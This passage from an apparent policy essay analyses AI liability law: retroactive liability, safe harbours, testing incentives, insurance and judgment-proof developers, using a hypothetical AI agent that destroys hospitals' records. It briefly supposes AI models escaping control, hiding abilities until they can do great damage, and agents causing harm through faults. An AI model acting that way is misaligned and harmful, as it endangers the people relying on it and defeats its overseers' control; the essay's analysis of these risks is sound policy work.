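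Coal companies did better in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). A 1992 law made Eastern pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners, at a cost of $50 million to $100 million, although it had stopped mining coal in 1965. Five justices found this unconstitutional, four because it took property without compensation and Justice Anthony Kennedy because it violated due process.

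Spence (2002), in *The Never Ending Story*, finds a common test despite the disagreement: whether the company could have foreseen the liability, and whether the liability is proportionate to its part in the problem. An AI developer would have trouble objecting on either ground. People could already sue over careless conduct and defective products when it released its model, and the AI LEAD Act would make it pay only for harm that its own failure or defective product caused.

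A broken promise would weaken the developer's position further. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in Eastern's case (U.S. Supreme Court, 1998), argued that the company had helped to make a "promise" of lifetime care, and that the miners had reasonably relied on it even though no court could enforce it. Kennedy answered that the important promises came after Eastern had left the industry, but a developer that published its own safety framework could not make that argument.

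Deployers have a better constitutional argument. The bill can make them pay in place of an insolvent developer, so section 501 could make a company liable in 2029 for using an ordinary AI agent in 2025. Spence thinks retroactive laws are most vulnerable when the government applies them to innocent parties who gained nothing from the harm, though a deployer would usually have gained something from the agent.

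Congress could also apply new liability to a shorter period of past conduct. In a 1984 case later discussed in *Eastern Enterprises*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that charged employers for leaving certain pension plans, including employers that had left in the five months before the law passed. Without those five months, employers could have avoided the charge by leaving while Congress was still debating. By the same reasoning, an AI law could cover models released after its sponsors introduced it, so that developers could not avoid liability by rushing out a release before it passed.

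### Superfund

The main precedent for large-scale retroactive liability is the Superfund law of 1980. The Congressional Research Service explains that the law authorised the federal government to clean up contaminated sites and made the parties connected to those sites pay, including past and present owners, companies that arranged for the waste's disposal, and some of the transporters who brought it. A company can owe the full cost of cleaning up a site even if it was careful, broke no law at the time and contributed only part of the waste.

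The statute never says that it covers waste dumped before 1980, but the courts have consistently held that it does. *United States v. Olin Corp* (1997) concerned a chemical plant in Alabama that had contaminated its own land since 1951. The trial judge decided that *Landgraf* had changed the rules and refused to apply the law to the older waste. None of the 22 federal courts that had already considered the question had refused, and the Eleventh Circuit reversed his decision. It reasoned that Congress must have meant the law to cover past conduct, because the law made former owners liable and Congress wanted polluters rather than taxpayers to pay for old sites.

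From 1980 to the end of fiscal year 2025, the government obtained about $52.5 billion in commitments, $44.2 billion to clean up sites and $8.3 billion to repay the agency's own costs, according to the EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*. Those figures leave out what companies and their insurers spent on lawyers. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 80% of enforcement actions completed up to 2007 had ended in agreements rather than going to judgment.

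In the 1990s, Republicans in Congress repeatedly tried and failed to end the retroactive liability. They and the companies objected especially to the agency's practice of pursuing the richest company at a site, which could have to pay for others that had gone bankrupt. Congress made only small concessions, such as a defence for innocent purchasers.

Superfund shows that courts will tolerate very expensive retroactive liability, but it is a weaker precedent for the AI LEAD Act than it first appears, because it mostly pays for cleaning up waste still in the ground. Congress dropped a proposal to compensate people for personal injuries and limited how far back the government could claim for damage to natural resources. An open-weight model with a dangerous fault is a little like buried waste, because copies remain in circulation and can keep doing harm. A suit over records an AI agent has already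 destroyed is more like the injury claims Congress left out.

### Whether it changes what developers do

A new liability law cannot change whether a developer finished its tests in the past, but a developer that expects the law to be retroactive has a reason to be careful before it is enacted.

Suppose that, in the hospital example, the hospitals have no realistic chance of winning under current law, but a retroactive law that let corporations sue would give them a 60% chance. Skipping the second week of testing adds $24 million to the average loss, so under the new law it would add $14.4 million to what the developer expects to pay. Skipping the week saves $5 million, so the developer expects to lose money by skipping it if it thinks the law has more than about a 35% chance of passing in time. If complete test records would make a jury more lenient and reduce the hospitals' chance of winning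 to 40%, that threshold falls to about 20%.

Those are high odds for a bill that has made as little progress as the AI LEAD Act. If the developer put the chance at 5%, the prospect of the law would add at most $1.3 million to the cost of skipping the week, and the developer would still skip it. The case for keeping records is stronger because they cost so little. Under the same assumptions, if the law passed, a developer that finished its tests would save $11.2 million on average by being able to prove it, so even a 5% chance of passage makes the records worth $560,000.

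After the law passes, a developer that runs an earlier model on its own servers can still carry out the missing week of tests, fix what it finds or withdraw the model. A law that covers only future harm gives it the same reason to do this as section 501 does. Section 501 also covers harm that has already happened. The developer can no longer prevent that harm, so the best reason to cover it is to compensate the victims.

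### Notice, insurance and hindsight

The usual objection to retroactive laws is that people should be able to find out the rules before they act. This objection is weaker for a developer that broke its own promise, because it knew it had promised two weeks of testing. But it may not have known what liability it would face for breaking that promise. In *Landgraf*, harassment was already illegal, and the Court still treated the new damages as an important change. A developer that had foreseen strict liability might have charged more or not released the model.

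Insurers have a similar problem. Suppose an insurer thinks the hospitals have a 5% chance of winning under existing law. If the developer skips the second week, the insurer expects to pay $4 million on average (5% of $80 million) and sets its price accordingly. If a retroactive law then raises the hospitals' chance to 60%, the expected payment rises to $48 million, and the insurer cannot charge more for the policy it already sold. After Superfund, insurers faced claims on policies they had sold decades earlier, and in the mid-1980s they excluded almost all pollution from standard business policies. Insurers can protect themselves by covering only claims made during the policy year, which lets them raise the price when the law changes, but then the developer bears the risk of a higher price.

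Hindsight is a problem in any negligence case, because a disaster looks more predictable after it has happened, and the problem is worse when the field changes quickly. Two weeks of outside testing might be generous in 2026 but look reckless to a jury in 2036. The AI LEAD Act reduces this problem by requiring that a design be judged as of the time of sale or distribution. For warnings, the victim must show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it with the knowledge then available. The claim for a dangerous defect has no such requirement, so a developer could owe damages for a danger that nobody had recognised.

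### Which version of the framework counts

A framework from the time of release can protect a developer from being judged in hindsight, because it records what the company then thought was reasonable. It can also be the best evidence against the company, so the court needs the version from that time in either case.

Suppose the developer promises two weeks of outside testing, stops after one, and releases the model in March. In June it changes its framework to promise only "outside testing where appropriate". A customer signs up in July, and in September that customer's agent destroys the hospitals' records.

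The March version matters for a claim that the developer tested carelessly, because it was in force when the developer cut the tests short. For a claim that the developer misled its customer, the court would look at what the customer had read before signing up, which may have been only the weaker version. The AI LEAD Act is less clear, because a design claim depends on the time of "sale or distribution", which for a model that customers use online could mean the release in March or the sale in July. Either way, the hospitals could use the March version to show that two weeks of testing was practical.

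If a developer promises ongoing work, such as monitoring a model for misuse, and drops that promise in June, it does not break the promise by failing to monitor in September. A court may still find that reasonable care required the monitoring.

The hospitals might also use the change itself as evidence. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs prove carelessness by citing safety improvements a company made after an accident, because allowing this would discourage companies from making them. The rule would not exclude this change, which weakened the framework, but the hospitals would have to show that the change was relevant to what happened in March.

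All of this depends on being able to prove what the framework said on a particular day. Developers can revise a framework several times in a year, as Anthropic did in 2026, and most keep no public record of changes to their blog posts or product pages. Copies in the Internet Archive help, but a court may require a witness to vouch for them. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that a trial judge should not have accepted an archived web page without such proof. It is safer for customers, journalists and regulators to save dated copies themselves. Legislators could also require developers to file every version with a public office, which would have to keep them indefinitely because section 303 has no final cut-off.

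### A release before the law and a disaster after it

Suppose the developer in the hospital example releases its model in 2027, a future Congress passes a law with the AI LEAD Act's terms in 2028, and the agent destroys the records in 2029. In 2030 the hospitals learn from a former employee that the developer had stopped its tests early.

If the law covered only later releases, the hospitals would have to rely on the old rules, and their negligence claim over the missing week would fail because of the 30% figure. Under section 501, the hospitals could sue for a dangerous defect if Congress had let corporations sue, and the 30% figure would not matter. They would have until 2033 or 2034 to sue, depending on whether a court thought they had discovered the "cause" when they traced the damage to the agent or when they heard about the tests.

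The developer's constitutional challenge would probably fail. The developer would owe $400 million, the amount of damage its own model did, and its promise of outside testing would show that it had recognised a need to look for faults. It would also have had a year after the law passed to run the missing tests.

A law that covered only future harm would give the hospitals the same claim. But if the agent had destroyed the records in 2027, the hospitals could recover only under section 501, and the developer could have done nothing after the law passed to prevent the loss.

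## Keeping developers willing to test, disclose and promise

Negligence, product liability and laws on deception all let plaintiffs use a developer's own promises and test results against it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less, write vaguely and avoid looking for some risks.

The Indiana Supreme Court had a similar worry about Wal-Mart's manual. Developers already write vaguely, though not necessarily for fear of lawsuits. Anthropic, for example, blamed competition when it weakened its framework. A vague promise may also drive away customers who prefer a company that commits to something definite. A decision not to look for risks is harder to discourage, because outsiders can read a weak promise but usually can't see that a developer never ran a test.

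### Why a developer might not look

Ramakrishnan takes this problem seriously, even though he defends negligence. A company that finds a danger creates evidence that its model can cause that kind of harm, which helps a plaintiff prove causation. The evidence also shows that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Thorough testing may persuade a jury that the company was careful, but the company can't count on that. Bad news about a product also hurts sales, so companies have some reason to avoid it even without lawsuits.

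Suppose the developer in the hospital example never promised a second week of testing and is deciding whether to run one. It expects the second week to produce some minor warnings that it won't act on. If the agent later destroys the records, those warnings will look much more serious and will raise the hospitals' chance of winning from 10% to 25%.

- **If it skips the second week**, it expects to pay $8 million in damages (20% × $400 million × 10%).
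- **If it runs the second week**, it expects to pay $14 million in damages (14% × $400 million × 25%) plus $5 million for the tests, or $19 million.

The developer saves $11 million by not looking, and the hospitals lose an extra $24 million on average.

Makers of cars and chemicals have the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test their products and report dangers. AI developers face far fewer such rules. Ramakrishnan also thinks ignorance is more dangerous in AI, because most of the expertise is inside a few companies. Nobody yet understands very well how a model might evade human control, and if the developers don't investigate, few outsiders can.

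Strict liability would not solve the problem. Evidence of recklessness would still bring punitive damages, and the developer would have even more reason to avoid evidence that its model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that could help with cyberattacks. If the developer runs it on its own servers, the logs may contain evidence that an attacker used it, but if the developer publishes the weights, which is more dangerous, the victims may never find out which model was used. Under negligence, the developer at least has to worry that a jury will think publishing was careless.

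Lawsuits uncover some information because plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal documents, and Ramakrishnan accepts that their investigations have probably helped expose dangerous products in other industries. But these investigations start after someone has been hurt, and lawyers can't obtain test results if no one ran the test.

He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects "perverse". He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that they are doing so before anyone is harmed.

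### Requiring tests and punishing ignorance

The most direct remedy is to make testing compulsory, so that a developer can't avoid creating the evidence. In the example, the expected penalty for skipping the second week would have to exceed $11 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and doesn't require any particular test.

A developer could also satisfy a testing rule by choosing tests it expected to pass, so someone else should choose them. Amodei now agrees. In a June 2026 essay, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), he called for qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Anthropic's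 accompanying framework would let the evaluators read the company's unredacted risk reports and publish their disagreements. The company's draft bill that leaked in October was weaker.

Another approach is to treat a failure to test as careless in itself. If this raised the hospitals' chance of winning against a developer that skipped tests above about 24%, the developer would expect to pay more than $19 million and would run the second week of testing. But the hospitals would still have to prove that the tests would have helped. Ramakrishnan notes that courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the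 carelessness caused it. This would help plaintiffs most when nobody knows how effective the missing test would have been, but against the hospitals, the developer could still cite the 30% figure.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that loses a case if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent evaluators. Tripling the damages would raise the expected bill for a developer that skips the testing from $8 million to $24 million, enough to make the second week worthwhile. For some catastrophes, he would also consider making directors and officers personally liable if the company had no independent evaluators. He doubts that even these measures would be enough. They apply only if the victims win, and a developer that has avoided collecting evidence is harder to beat in court.

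### Protecting incident reports

Legislators can also reduce the legal risk of disclosure by keeping certain reports out of court. American law already does this in other fields. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, plaintiffs generally can't use hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations, although they can still get the patient's medical records. In a suit over a plane crash, they can use the National Transportation Safety Board's factual findings but not its conclusions about the cause. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives similar protection to the reports it requires.

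These laws protect the report but not the underlying facts. Otherwise, a developer could hide its server logs from the hospitals by attaching them to a report. SB 53 gives incident reports more limited protection, exempting them from public records requests without barring them from court.

Protecting test results from use in a lawsuit makes testing less risky for developers, but doesn't by itself give them a reason to test. If the hospitals could not use the results of the second week, their chance of winning would fall back to 10%. The developer would then expect to pay $5.6 million in damages and $5 million for the tests, a total of $10.6 million, which is still more than the $8 million it expects to pay if it skips the tests. Protection works better when combined with a rule against failing to test. The tests would then be worthwhile if the hospitals' chance of beating a developer that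 skipped them exceeded about 13%, compared with 24% without protection.

The Trump administration has relied on threats instead. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that after Anthropic disclosed a breach in October, the government's Super Intelligence Force warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The force did not say what would happen to companies that stayed silent. California's allegation that OpenAI published only some of its more than 80 losses of control suggests that developers need a clearer rule.

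### The safe-harbour bargain

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Supporters hope that developers will accept outside scrutiny in exchange for legal protection. The main proposals differ greatly in their conditions and the protection they offer.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Protection | What voids it | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
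| Dean Ball's plan | Get certified by a licensed private body and pass yearly audits | Immunity from tort suits over other people's misuse | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, or loss of the certificate or the certifier's licence | Published in 2025 |
| California's SB 813, March 2025 | Have the model or application certified by a private body | Complete defence to injury and property claims | Intentional misconduct, or loss of the certificate before the injury | Amended after criticism |
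| SB 813, May 2025 | The same | Presumption that the developer took due care | Evidence to the contrary | Dropped by January 2026 |
| SB 813, final version | Nothing, since audits are voluntary | None, but an audit is relevant evidence | Not applicable | Signed in September 2026 |
| Senator Lummis's RISE Act | Publish a model card and design specification, and explain known limitations | Immunity for AI errors when professionals use the product for clients | Recklessness, fraud, wilful misconduct or failure to update the documents | Introduced in June 2025 |
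| Illinois's SB 3444 | Publish safety and transparency reports | Limits on suits over "critical harms" | Intentional or reckless conduct | Before the legislature in April 2026 |

Ball (2025) makes the fullest argument for such a bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He expects AI to be as basic to the economy as the phone, and nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster used a phone. He argues that because intelligence is useful for almost everything, almost any misuse of it could count as foreseeable. He also complains that lawyers go after the richest company rather than the one most at fault, and that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims. The comparable figure for the federal vaccine compensation programme is 85%.

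The phone company comparison supports Ball's scheme less than it seems to. As he acknowledges, many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas developers could choose whether to join the scheme.

Ball's safe harbour is fairly narrow, though. It would not cover a model that escaped during testing, or claims under consumer protection law. It probably would not cover the hospital example either, because the agent destroyed the records through a fault and nobody misused it. If a customer had deliberately told the agent to wipe the records, a certified developer would be immune unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He would also accept a weaker version that ended immunity above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

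### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, has promoted a similar idea. It wants experts to define reasonable care in advance and keep the definition up to date, because it doubts that jurors can judge what a company should have done ten years earlier in "a very messy and very nascent field". It sponsored SB 813, a bill that California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025.

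The first version went much further than Ball's plan. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have protected deployers and users as well as developers, even if they were negligent. In the committee's hypothetical example, a company notices serious problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

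McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption of due care that covered only developers. By January 2026 the bill no longer included that presumption either, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), and the trade association TechNet was complaining that the bill lacked "clear incentives". The final version passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly 53–4, according to Sen. McNerney's office. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving auditors.

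A developer that volunteers for an audit therefore gets some evidence it can show a jury and perhaps its customers' trust. These benefits may not persuade many developers to volunteer, but they leave victims' rights intact.

### The federal and Illinois bills

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act covers AI mistakes in the work of professionals such as doctors and lawyers. The professional would remain responsible to the patient or client. The developer would have to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way for the product to fail. This would give developers a reason to disclose the faults they know about, but not to look for more. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

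Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers in the largest disasters. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes the bill's critical harms as including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill uses very similar thresholds to impose strict liability. If an agent destroyed the records of 26 hospitals, at a cost of $1.04 billion, the developer would have to pay under the Institute's bill even if it had been careful, but could be protected under SB 3444 even if it had been careless.

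The Illinois threshold could also let a careless developer owe less for causing more damage. It could owe $960 million if its agent destroyed the records of 24 hospitals, but nothing if the agent destroyed a 25th hospital's records and brought the loss to $1 billion, as long as the developer could show that it had published its reports and had not acted recklessly. The hospitals would argue that knowingly abandoning a promised test was reckless.

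### Weak conditions and unpaid victims

A badly written safe harbour can make developers even less willing to test and disclose. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that if only intentional misconduct voids the protection, companies have a reason not to examine a certified system, because then nobody can show they knew it was dangerous. Exceptions for recklessness have a similar weakness, because recklessness usually involves ignoring a known risk. Legislators could reduce this problem by making the protection depend on continued testing and prompt disclosure.

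Certifiers may also compete to please developers, who choose and pay them. Ball responds that developers would avoid certifiers with a poor reputation, because if the government revoked a lax certifier's licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection. But revocation would also hurt careful developers, and officials might hesitate to use such a drastic power. Fathom, which was sponsoring the bill, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers, so it had an interest in the bill. The final law lets auditors take money from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

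The other major criticism is that victims go unpaid. Suppose the hospitals would normally have a 60% chance of winning whether or not the developer finished its tests. Complete immunity reduces that chance to zero, so the developer has no financial reason to run the second week unless its certifier requires it. A presumption that halved the hospitals' chance to 30% would be much less harmful, because skipping the week would still add $7.2 million to the developer's expected damages, more than the $5 million it saves.

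A safe harbour could even strengthen a promise if it protected only developers that kept their promises, because the low threshold of one in sixteen would apply again. But the hospitals would have to bear the average loss of $56 million that remains after two full weeks of testing.

The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that developers don't need immunity, because courts already let companies use compliance with good standards as evidence of care. This practice gives developers less certainty than a safe harbour, but it lets a court reject a certificate that the certifier should never have issued.

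### The row over a "liability shield"

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and said they would need government help to coordinate worldwide and make safety standards legally binding. Sam Altman also wanted governments to put guardrails around the technology. Critics of the two men suspected they wanted something in return.

The critics disagreed about which exemption the companies wanted. Senator Hawley said they wanted an antitrust exemption, which would let rivals agree to slow down without risking a suit for collusion. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they wanted a "liability shield", and that the administration would not give them one. "These labs need to take responsibility for themselves," he said. The two are very different, since an antitrust exemption would not stop the hospitals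 from suing.

Pringle doesn't quote Amodei or Altman asking for protection from injury suits. Bessent's accusation fits OpenAI's earlier lobbying better. OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April, saying that the bill focused on reducing serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also warned in its testimony against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". Anthropic's 2024 proposal to California legislators, by contrast, would still have made a developer pay for carelessness that contributed to a catastrophe.

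Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Sacks wants product liability to discipline developers and opposes making them seek approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He told CBS that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

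Relying on lawsuits avoids the delays and lobbying that come with an approval system. But as long as American courts disagree about whether an AI model is a product, existing law may not provide the discipline Sacks wants. Constantin cites Europe as a place that has already chosen strict product liability, but Europe had to pass a new law to get it and also regulates AI developers.

In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objects that people are treating a good argument for liability as an argument against regulation. He points out that aviation has and needs both. He had made the same argument at a Senate hearing in 2023. When Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't "just let people sue you", Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

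Marcus is right that liability and regulation are compatible. Bessent could refuse to shield developers from lawsuits and still support compulsory testing, which would produce evidence that plaintiffs need. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and he called for regulation as well as liability.

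## Making sure the developer can pay

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that a developer can pay whatever a court awards. A company that can't is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, showed that this weakens deterrence as well as leaving victims short of money. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. Such people are less careful than they should be and take on activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. Shavell imagines an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage because it has only $100 million to lose.

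In the hospital example, suppose the hospitals are certain to sue and win under strict liability. Skipping the second week of testing saves the developer $5 million but raises the chance of disaster by six percentage points, which adds 6% of whatever the developer can pay to its expected bill. That addition exceeds the saving only if the developer has more than about $83 million. A developer with $50 million would skip the week, because its expected bill would rise by only $3 million.

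### A catastrophe larger than the company

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose between three safety regimes.

| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Average total cost to society | Developer's average cost under strict liability |
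|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The last two columns add each regime's price to the average loss. They differ because society can lose $200 billion but the developer only $5 billion. The comprehensive regime is the cheapest for society, but under strict liability the developer picks the basic one.

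Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If the courts require the advanced regime, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million that the basic regime costs it on average. If the courts require the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, far more than the average of $60 million it still costs to ignore the standard, so the developer ignores it and risks bankruptcy.

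By Ramakrishnan's figures, negligence gives the developer too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, although he says it gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive regimes. A developer on the basic regime would save $50 million on average by escaping liability altogether, but the comprehensive regime costs $190 million more.

Even the advanced regime is worth paying for only if juries are fairly predictable. The developer needs to believe there is more than a 60% chance that a jury would accept the regime as reasonable. Clear industry standards would help. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that following best practice in testing offers some protection against ruin.

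Economists disagree about whether negligence has this advantage. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money rather than effort. Safety is cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt, because the money it spends on safety could otherwise go to victims. In Ramakrishnan's example, this effect lowers the developer's average costs by at most $250,000, and the basic regime is still the cheapest under strict liability.

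Richer developers behave better under either rule. Under negligence, the comprehensive regime becomes a developer's cheapest option once the developer has more than $30 billion to lose, provided that regime is the legal standard. Under strict liability, the threshold is $37.5 billion. Both sums are far below the $200 billion needed to compensate everyone the developer might hurt. Anthropic raised more than twice the amount needed for deterrence in its November listing, though it may have spent a lot of that on computing power by the time any victims won a judgment.

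### Compulsory insurance

A company with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's defendant with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear. Legislators can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

Suppose strict liability applies and the developer in the hospital example has to carry $400 million of cover. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is $56 million for a developer that finishes its tests and $80 million for one that stops early. Breaking the promise now costs $24 million, and the developer pays it whether or not the disaster happens. The hospitals' 30% problem disappears, because the insurer only has to estimate the risk. Even the lower premium exceeds the $50 million the developer expects to earn from the release, so the developer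 will probably hold the model back until it is safer.

This works much less well under negligence because the hospitals would lose on causation. The insurer would not expect to pay for the missing week and so would have no reason to charge for it.

Compulsory insurance also fails if the insurer can't tell whether the developer finished the tests. The premium is the same either way and the insurer pays for any disaster, so the developer saves $5 million by stopping early. Shavell proves that under these conditions, compulsory full cover leads companies to take no care at all, even where the fear of losing their own assets would have made them take some. Insurers can leave part of the loss with the developer, but in the hospital example that part would have to be more than $83 million to make finishing the tests worthwhile.

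A developer might also lie to its insurer about the tests. Insurers can often cancel a policy if the customer lied about something important, which would punish the developer but leave the hospitals with nothing. A compulsory insurance law should therefore make the insurer pay the victims anyway and recover the money from the developer.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been wary of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

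Insurers worry most about losses that happen at the same time. A fault in a popular model could hurt thousands of its users on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. Unsettled law on AI liability also makes the insurance harder to price.

Other companies have entered the market for AI insurance. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the same year with a plan to combine insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard.

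These insurers inspect an AI product before they cover it. But they mostly serve businesses that sell or use particular AI tools, so they have more reason to measure how often a customer-service agent makes mistakes than to check whether a frontier developer kept the promises in its safety framework. Insurers also rarely publish their prices, so outsiders can't easily see how large a discount a careful company gets.

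The limits are also low for the largest developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would not pay for the ten hospitals' records. It is also only 0.15% of the $200 billion loss in Ramakrishnan's example, so a law that required private cover for the full loss would in practice be a ban.

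### Bonds and reserves

Legislators could instead require a developer to set money aside before releasing a model, or to buy a bond from a company that guarantees payment. In the hospital example, a reserve of just over $83 million would make the second week of testing worthwhile, and $400 million would pay the hospitals in full. If tying up money costs the developer 10% a year, the smaller reserve costs about $8.3 million a year and the larger one $40 million.

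Shavell thinks minimum asset requirements are too blunt. A chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage but cause only $100,000 on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would shut out companies that would gladly pay for the average harm. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) again warns that such requirements may exclude companies with few assets from activities they ought to be free to pursue. Requiring AI developers to hold a large reserve would favour the richest and be hardest on those that give their models away.

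### Punitive damages for near misses

Some catastrophes are too large for any insurer or reserve to cover. Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster, he would let the court add punitive damages, even if the developer was not reckless.

Suppose that in Ramakrishnan's example the same weakness is 20 times as likely to cause a $50 million accident as a catastrophe. The chance of the smaller accident is then 20% under the basic regime, 10% under the advanced one and 2% under the comprehensive one. If the developer had to pay more than about $1.6 billion for each smaller accident, the comprehensive regime would become its cheapest option under strict liability. A company with $5 billion could pay that amount.

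The Constitution may not allow such a large award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $500 million for each small accident. It would then choose the advanced regime, which is better than the basic one but still leaves an average loss of $1 billion.

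Weil's proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first, and a model that hid its abilities until it could do enormous damage might not cause any. Developers would have a strong reason to conceal near misses, so the rule would also need mandatory incident reporting.

### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per nuclear reactor and companies were unwilling to build without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 promised up to $500 million of government money on top of the private cover and capped the industry's liability.

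The industry has since taken over most of the government's share. The operator of a large reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry doesn't have to pay more than this, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. After a serious accident, operators also can't avoid liability by showing that they were careful.

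Suppose ten AI developers made a similar agreement and each pledged up to $5 billion. Victims of the $200 billion catastrophe could then collect $50 billion rather than $5 billion. But the developer that caused it would still lose only $5 billion, so it would still choose the basic regime on its own.

The other nine members would want it to choose differently. A developer on the basic regime costs the pool as a whole an average of $510 million, compared with $300 million on the advanced regime and $250 million on the comprehensive one. A pool that could inspect and expel its members would therefore require the comprehensive regime. Nuclear operators set up a similar system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an institute that inspects and rates their plants. AI developers might need an antitrust exemption to do the same.

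The government could also cover the rest of the loss and charge the developer a fee for it. In Ramakrishnan's example, a fair fee for the $195 billion that the developer can't pay would be $1.95 billion with the basic regime and $195 million with the comprehensive one, so the developer would choose the comprehensive regime. Unless the fee varied with the risk, public backing would help victims at taxpayers' expense without improving safety. To set the fee, officials would have to know how dangerous each model was. They know far more about the dangers of reactors, which need a federal licence and have inspectors on site.

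### Parent companies and investors

Another remedy is to hold the developer's owners liable. Shavell notes that making a parent company liable reduces risk if the parent has its own assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. Without this liability, a rich company could put its riskiest models in a subsidiary with almost no money.

American courts usually protect shareholders, including parent companies, from a company's debts. They make exceptions when the owners have abused that protection, for example by treating the company's money as their own. A parent can also be liable for its own actions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case under the Superfund law, the Supreme Court held that a parent could be directly liable for pollution from its subsidiary's plant if it had run the plant itself. By analogy, a parent that ordered its subsidiary to cut the second week of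 testing might owe the hospitals damages for its own carelessness.

Legislators could go further and make every shareholder pay a share of any unpaid damages in proportion to their stake. If $195 billion went unpaid, someone who owned a millionth of the company would owe $195,000. A venture capital fund with a board seat could respond by asking to see the test results, but most small shareholders could only sell their shares.

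### Character.AI's bankruptcy

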